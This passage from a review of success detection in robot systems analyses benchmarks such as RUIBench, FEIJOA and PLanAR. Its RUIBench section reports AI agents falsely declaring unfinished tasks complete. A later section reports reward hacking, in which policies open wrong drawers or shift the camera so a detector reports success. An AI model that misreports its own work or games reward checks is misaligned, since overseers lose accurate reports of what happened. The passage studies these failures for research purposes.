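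The team ran ten trials in each of 25 unfamiliar settings. Retrying raised the success rate from 74.4% to 90%, and successful trials took 1.31 tries on average. False completions occurred in 4.8% of trials, or about 12 of 250, and made up roughly half of the remaining failures. If first tries failed as often as they did without the detector, GPT-4o accepted at most about a fifth of the failed tries it saw, which is good for a 2024 model. Asking about specific states may have helped. For drawers, GPT-4o had to judge whether the arm had grasped the handle and opened the drawer, and whether the drawer was open in the last frame. The team didn't compare these questions with a plain one about success.

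Many of the errors came from poor views. The robot's own cameras often didn't show clearly whether it had picked up a bag, so GPT-4o judged many failed attempts successful, and retrying improved that task by only 4 points. GPT-4o also sometimes judged a closed cabinet door to be open because the door had a hole in it.

In some other failures, the robot picked up a tissue but dragged the box off the table with it. GPT-4o's question was only about whether the gripper had grasped the tissue, so the correct answer would have been yes.

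### Agents that declare their own tasks finished

In newer systems, a general-purpose model often controls the robot and decides when to stop. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng et al., 2026) tested two such agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra), on 30 simulated tasks. These included building a toy house from a picture and seating a graphics card in its slot. Each agent attempted every task through 13 interfaces, which ranged from setting joint angles to calling ready-made skills such as "pick".

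The agent had to declare the task complete, since reaching the goal didn't end a run. The benchmark scored the outcome separately without telling the agent. The table covers one run per task and interface, or 390 runs per agent.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a claim of success | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs that ended in a claim of success | 82.1% | 70.9% |

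These percentages work out to 96 false claims in 117 failed runs for Claude Code, and 78 in 110 for Codex. They also imply that both agents claimed success in every run that succeeded. As judges of their own work, both therefore had a success recall of 1.00, but their failure recall was only 0.18 for Claude Code and 0.29 for Codex, giving balanced accuracies of 0.59 and 0.65. Even these failure recalls and balanced accuracies may be too high, because a run that reached its time or turn limit also ended without a claim, whether or not the agent had noticed the failure.

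Comparing interfaces by the share of failed runs that end in a false claim of completion can be misleading. Claude Code made a false claim in 71% of its failed runs when it issued one action at a time through three of the interfaces, and in 86% when it wrote short programs. But it failed less often with programs, so the number of false claims fell from 27 to 19 in 90 runs. Agents that work one action at a time may run out of turns more often, which would end more of their failed runs without a claim.

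### Whether the agent could see the failure

Bai and colleagues then tested whether the failures were visible. In a new conversation without the history of the attempt, they gave GPT-6 Astra the instruction, any hint that came with the task and the last images the agent had received before declaring success. GPT-6 Astra recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

On 23 of the 30 tasks, the judge wrongly rejected only 4.6% of Claude Code's true completions and 1.3% of Codex's. The team left out six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final frame, such as playing a tune, because the judge rejected many true completions there. They left out a seventh, folding a T-shirt, because neither agent succeeded at it in these runs. The low rejection rates are therefore partly due to the choice of tasks, and the paper doesn't give the rates for all 30.

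The percentages are consistent with 47 false claims for each agent, of which the judge identified 33 as false for Claude Code and 38 for Codex. If those counts are right, the analysis leaves out about half of Claude Code's false claims and 40% of Codex's. On the tasks it covers, a second check in a fresh context would clearly have been worthwhile under the break-even condition. The chance of a second yes on a wrongly accepted failure was about 0.30 for Claude Code and 0.19 for Codex, compared with 0.95 and 0.99 on a true success.

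The Codex result is good evidence that poor image perception wasn't the main problem, because the judge and the agent used the same underlying model and the agent had already received the images. The Claude Code result is weaker evidence, because the judge was a different model and may have interpreted the images better.

In one run, Codex had to set up a row of dominoes that would topple towards a bell. It mentioned that a blue domino had fallen over, but didn't treat this as a failure and declared the task complete. The fresh judge noticed the same domino and concluded that the chain was broken. In another run, Codex had to put a white knight on the square of a captured king. It reported that the knight was on the right square but lying on its side, whereas the judge saw it near the edge of the board. Here Codex seems to have misread the knight's position as well.

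It is less clear which feature of the fresh context helped. The judge didn't see the history of the attempt, which could have misled it, but it also had far fewer images to consider and a direct question to answer. The agent may never have considered that question. Of the false claims that the judge recognised, Codex seems to have made 92% without taking another look, and Claude Code 70%. A useful next experiment, which Bai and colleagues didn't try, would be to ask the agent directly, inside its existing conversation, whether the final images show success.

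### A separate verifier on a mobile robot

*FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate verifier on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the robot's actions. For steps that needed a visual check, such as placing an object or wiping a whiteboard, an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, judged whether the step had worked. This verifier saw only a statement of the intended result and images from before and after the step.

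The team took 20 failed placing and wiping steps from 50 real-world trials. They rebuilt the agent's conversation up to each step and had the agent choose the next action again, with three different amounts of evidence.

| Evidence given to the agent | Failed steps it marked as done |
|---|---|
| Text report of the step's status | 9 of 20 |
| Text report and before-and-after images | 6 of 20 |
| Text report, images and the verifier's verdict | 2 of 20 |

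When the agent received only the text report, it often requested an image, and it then usually recognised the failure. When it received the pictures automatically, it still missed almost a third of the failures. Agarwal and colleagues think the verifier did better because it was asked a direct question and saw nothing else that could bias it.

The choice of steps favours the verifier. All 20 failures come from its own failure verdicts, which were checked by hand, so the test contains none of the failures it missed. If the agent received those same verdicts in the replay, every warning was correct. In that case, the 2 in the last row counts the times the agent ignored a correct warning, not the verifier's mistakes. The verifier may catch most failures, as the paper states, but this test can't show that.

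The selection also distorts the comparison between the verifier and the agent with images. If the two were equally good but made different mistakes, choosing only failures that the verifier had caught would still give the verifier a perfect score and leave the agent with some misses. The six misses therefore don't show that the agent's long history made it a worse judge.

The same objection applies to RUIBench, which tested the judge only on failures that the agent had missed. It is weaker there because the agents recognised so few of their own failures. A judge no better than Codex would have been unlikely to recognise 81% of the failures that Codex missed.

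A fairer test of FEIJOA would use a random sample of steps, including those the verifier passed, and have people label each one. It would also include successful steps, since the replay doesn't show how often a false alarm makes the robot repeat finished work. With only 20 steps, even the drop from 6 to 2 could be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues' complete system finished 35 of its 50 tasks, and 17 of those successes followed a failed check or a failed tool call. In one case, the robot wiped the whiteboard a second time because the first wipe had left part of the drawing. They didn't run complete trials without the verifier, so its contribution to these results is unknown. Better verdicts did improve results for the web agent under Andrade and colleagues' two-step judge.

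### Checking every step

A system can also try to catch errors earlier by checking each action. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks that used the robot's state and camera measurements to determine whether each grasp and placement had worked. The checks agreed with human labels on 97% of grasps and 80% of placements.

When the system reported failed actions to the agent and retried them, the share of failed runs that ended in a false claim of completion fell from 87.5% to 75.0%. But the success rate also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%, so the number of false claims in 60 runs rose from 14 to 15. Only 2 of 32 retries recovered a failed grasp. A robot can also complete every grasp and placement and still fail the task, for example by putting a block in the wrong position.

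Frequent checks create a different problem when the checking model wrongly answers no. *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot system that breaks a task into actions with expected effects, much as DKPROMPT does. For example, after the robot picks up a can, a vision-language model checks whether the gripper is holding it. The team tested several models on 61 such checks from real runs. They also ran 20 complete sorting trials with most of the models, using the same model for nearly every part of the system.

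Sorting three objects requires six checks. If each check is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the run, 0.9⁶, or 53%, of runs will succeed. The table shows the success rate calculated this way from each model's measured accuracy, alongside the results of the sorting trials.

| Model | Correct checks | Runs expected to pass six checks | Sorting trials completed |
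|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 98% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics | 95% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 75% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-4o* | 69% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 58% | 4% | 0% |

*With a separate program to locate objects.

The simple formula predicts the order of the models well. Most did somewhat worse than predicted, presumably because the robot can also fail by misplacing an object or choosing a bad grasp. Qwen3-VL-Plus did slightly better than predicted, which could be chance. A run can also still succeed after a wrong "no", because the system tries the action again.

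Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-5.2 failed mainly because their checks were unreliable, and a common error was to judge a successful action as a failure. After the robot had picked up an object, the model might report that the gripper was empty. In one published answer, a Qwen model concluded that the robot had failed to pick up a can, on the grounds that no can was visible in the scene. This reasoning is poor because a successful pick would also remove the can from the table.

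GPT-5.2's trouble seems specific to these checks, since it judged 16 finished scenes without error when asked whether the whole task was complete. An object in the gripper may be harder to recognise from the robot's shoulder camera than one on a table. The wording may also have contributed, because the expected effect in the published examples reads "holding ?x", with a placeholder where the object's name should be, and GPT-5.2 comments on this in its answer.

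Leaving out the checks isn't a good solution either, because a robot without them acts as if every answer were yes. In one experiment, a person took a piece of fruit out of the gripper and put it back on the table. Versions of the system without checks carried on, while the full system detected the change and picked up the fruit again. When the team disturbed a block-stacking task, the version without checks never succeeded, because one early mistake ruined the stack.

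### Adding errors to a success detector

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of false "finished" and false "unfinished" judgements separately. In the simulated system it describes, a vision-language model acts as the planner and gives a two-armed robot one short command at a time, such as "put the banana in the bowl". A success detector decides when the robot has finished a command and the planner should choose the next one.

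To make the detector as accurate as possible, the team gave it information from the simulator about which objects were touching. Its instructions also included state conditions, such as counting an object as picked up only if it was touching the gripper and not the table. On tasks with indirect instructions, the system succeeded 80.9% of the time with this detector and 72.6% with a fixed eight-second timer. On long tasks, the reported success rates were 57.4% with the detector and 52.4% with the timer, but the paper also lists 58.2% for what appears to be the same timer setup, so the gain on long tasks is uncertain.

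The team then added random errors to the detector's answers. In one set of runs, it wrongly answered yes with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, and in another it wrongly answered no at the same rates. At 10%, neither kind of error hurt performance, which rose slightly. At higher rates, wrong yeses reduced success drastically, while wrong noes had only a moderate effect. The paper shows these results only in a chart.

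According to Hu and colleagues, a wrong "yes" about whether a command is complete makes the planner move on to a new command before the robot has finished the old one. After a wrong "no", the robot keeps working on the same command, and a later check will probably give the right answer.

Random errors widen this difference because the detector checks repeatedly, and each check has a new chance of being wrong. If the detector wrongly answers yes 30% of the time, it has only a 17% chance of getting through five checks of an unfinished command without a wrong yes. If it wrongly answers no 50% of the time, it has only a 3% chance of missing a finished command in all five checks. The chance of a wrong yes therefore grows while the robot works, whereas later checks soon correct a wrong no.

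Real errors are less random than those in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. If the robot's arm hides a cup, the detector may give the same wrong answer until the arm moves. Hu and colleagues point out that a persistent wrong no could leave the robot stuck on a finished command, so their experiment probably understates the harm from wrong noes. It may also overstate the harm from wrong yeses, because a real detector that correctly rejects an unfinished step once will often reject it again, instead of running a new 30% risk of a wrong yes at each check.

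The lack of harm at 10% may be because a planner that regains control too early observes the current scene and can repeat the command. The team's finding that shorter fixed timers generally improved performance fits this explanation. A planner that drives the robot to another room after each yes would have less opportunity to recover, which may be why the household robot built by Choe and colleagues did so much worse when it checked for completion every ten seconds.

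### When false completions become rewards

A detector used for training also shapes the policy's future behaviour, and the harm from its errors depends on which failures it accepts. Suppose a detector accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, regardless of the kind of failure. The average reward is then 0.30 + 0.60 × the success rate, so the policy can increase its reward only by succeeding more often. The errors slow learning but don't push it in the wrong direction.

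Now suppose the detector accepts 60% of attempts that open the wrong drawer and only 5% of attempts that move nothing. If the policy turns ten failures that move nothing into ten correct openings, it gains 8.5 rewards on average. If it turns them into ten wrong openings, it still gains 5.5. The policy therefore has a much stronger incentive to open a drawer than to find the right one.

Luo and colleagues measured this effect in the cabinet experiment, where training on Robometer's rewards increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Three more training runs per reward showed the same pattern. They also trained three policies on rewards from RoboReward-8B, and wrong-drawer failures increased in all three. These failures didn't increase in the runs that used the simulator's record as the reward. The task, layout and training method were the same in those runs, so the learned reward must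 be the cause.

The increase began at the first checkpoint the team evaluated, so training for too long didn't cause it. It also didn't depend on how far the wrong drawer had to move to count as open, for any threshold from 5 to 40 millimetres. Policies trained on Robometer's rewards ended up about as different from the starting policy as those trained on rewards without the problem, so larger changes to the policy are unlikely to explain the increase.

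*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports that a judge whose acceptance depends on the state of the scene can affect learning, but the effect varies substantially between settings.

In the worst cases, a policy learns to produce images that the detector mistakes for success. *SOLE-R1* describes policies that moved the camera or the objects so that the model confidently reported success, although the task was not complete. It attributes 35% to 42% of the failures of general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to hallucinated success, compared with 9% for its own specially trained model. The nut-assembly policy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* also learned to exploit false completion judgements.

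Making the detector stricter can also make it harder for a policy to learn. The model trained for *SOLE-R1* tends to give low scores when it is uncertain, which makes it harder to exploit. But the policy may then get no reward for near-misses, which it often has to pass through before its first success.

### When false completions become data labels

If a developer used every RUIBench run that the agent declared complete as a training example, 26% of the examples from Claude Code and 22% of those from Codex would be failures. Bai and colleagues avoided this when they trained a small model to use the interfaces. They took some of their examples from another agent's runs and kept only the runs that the benchmark's scorer had marked successful. Developers who collect data on real robots usually have no such scorer.

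Wrong labels have caused less measured harm than wrong rewards. In Du and colleagues' gear experiment, a slightly less accurate filter made little difference to the resulting policies. One likely reason is that a policy trained by imitation copies the accepted failures roughly in proportion to their number, whereas reinforcement learning favours the failures that earn the most reward. The harm grows if the developer repeats the filtering and training, because each new policy produces more of the failures that the filter accepted last time, and the same filter is likely to accept them again.
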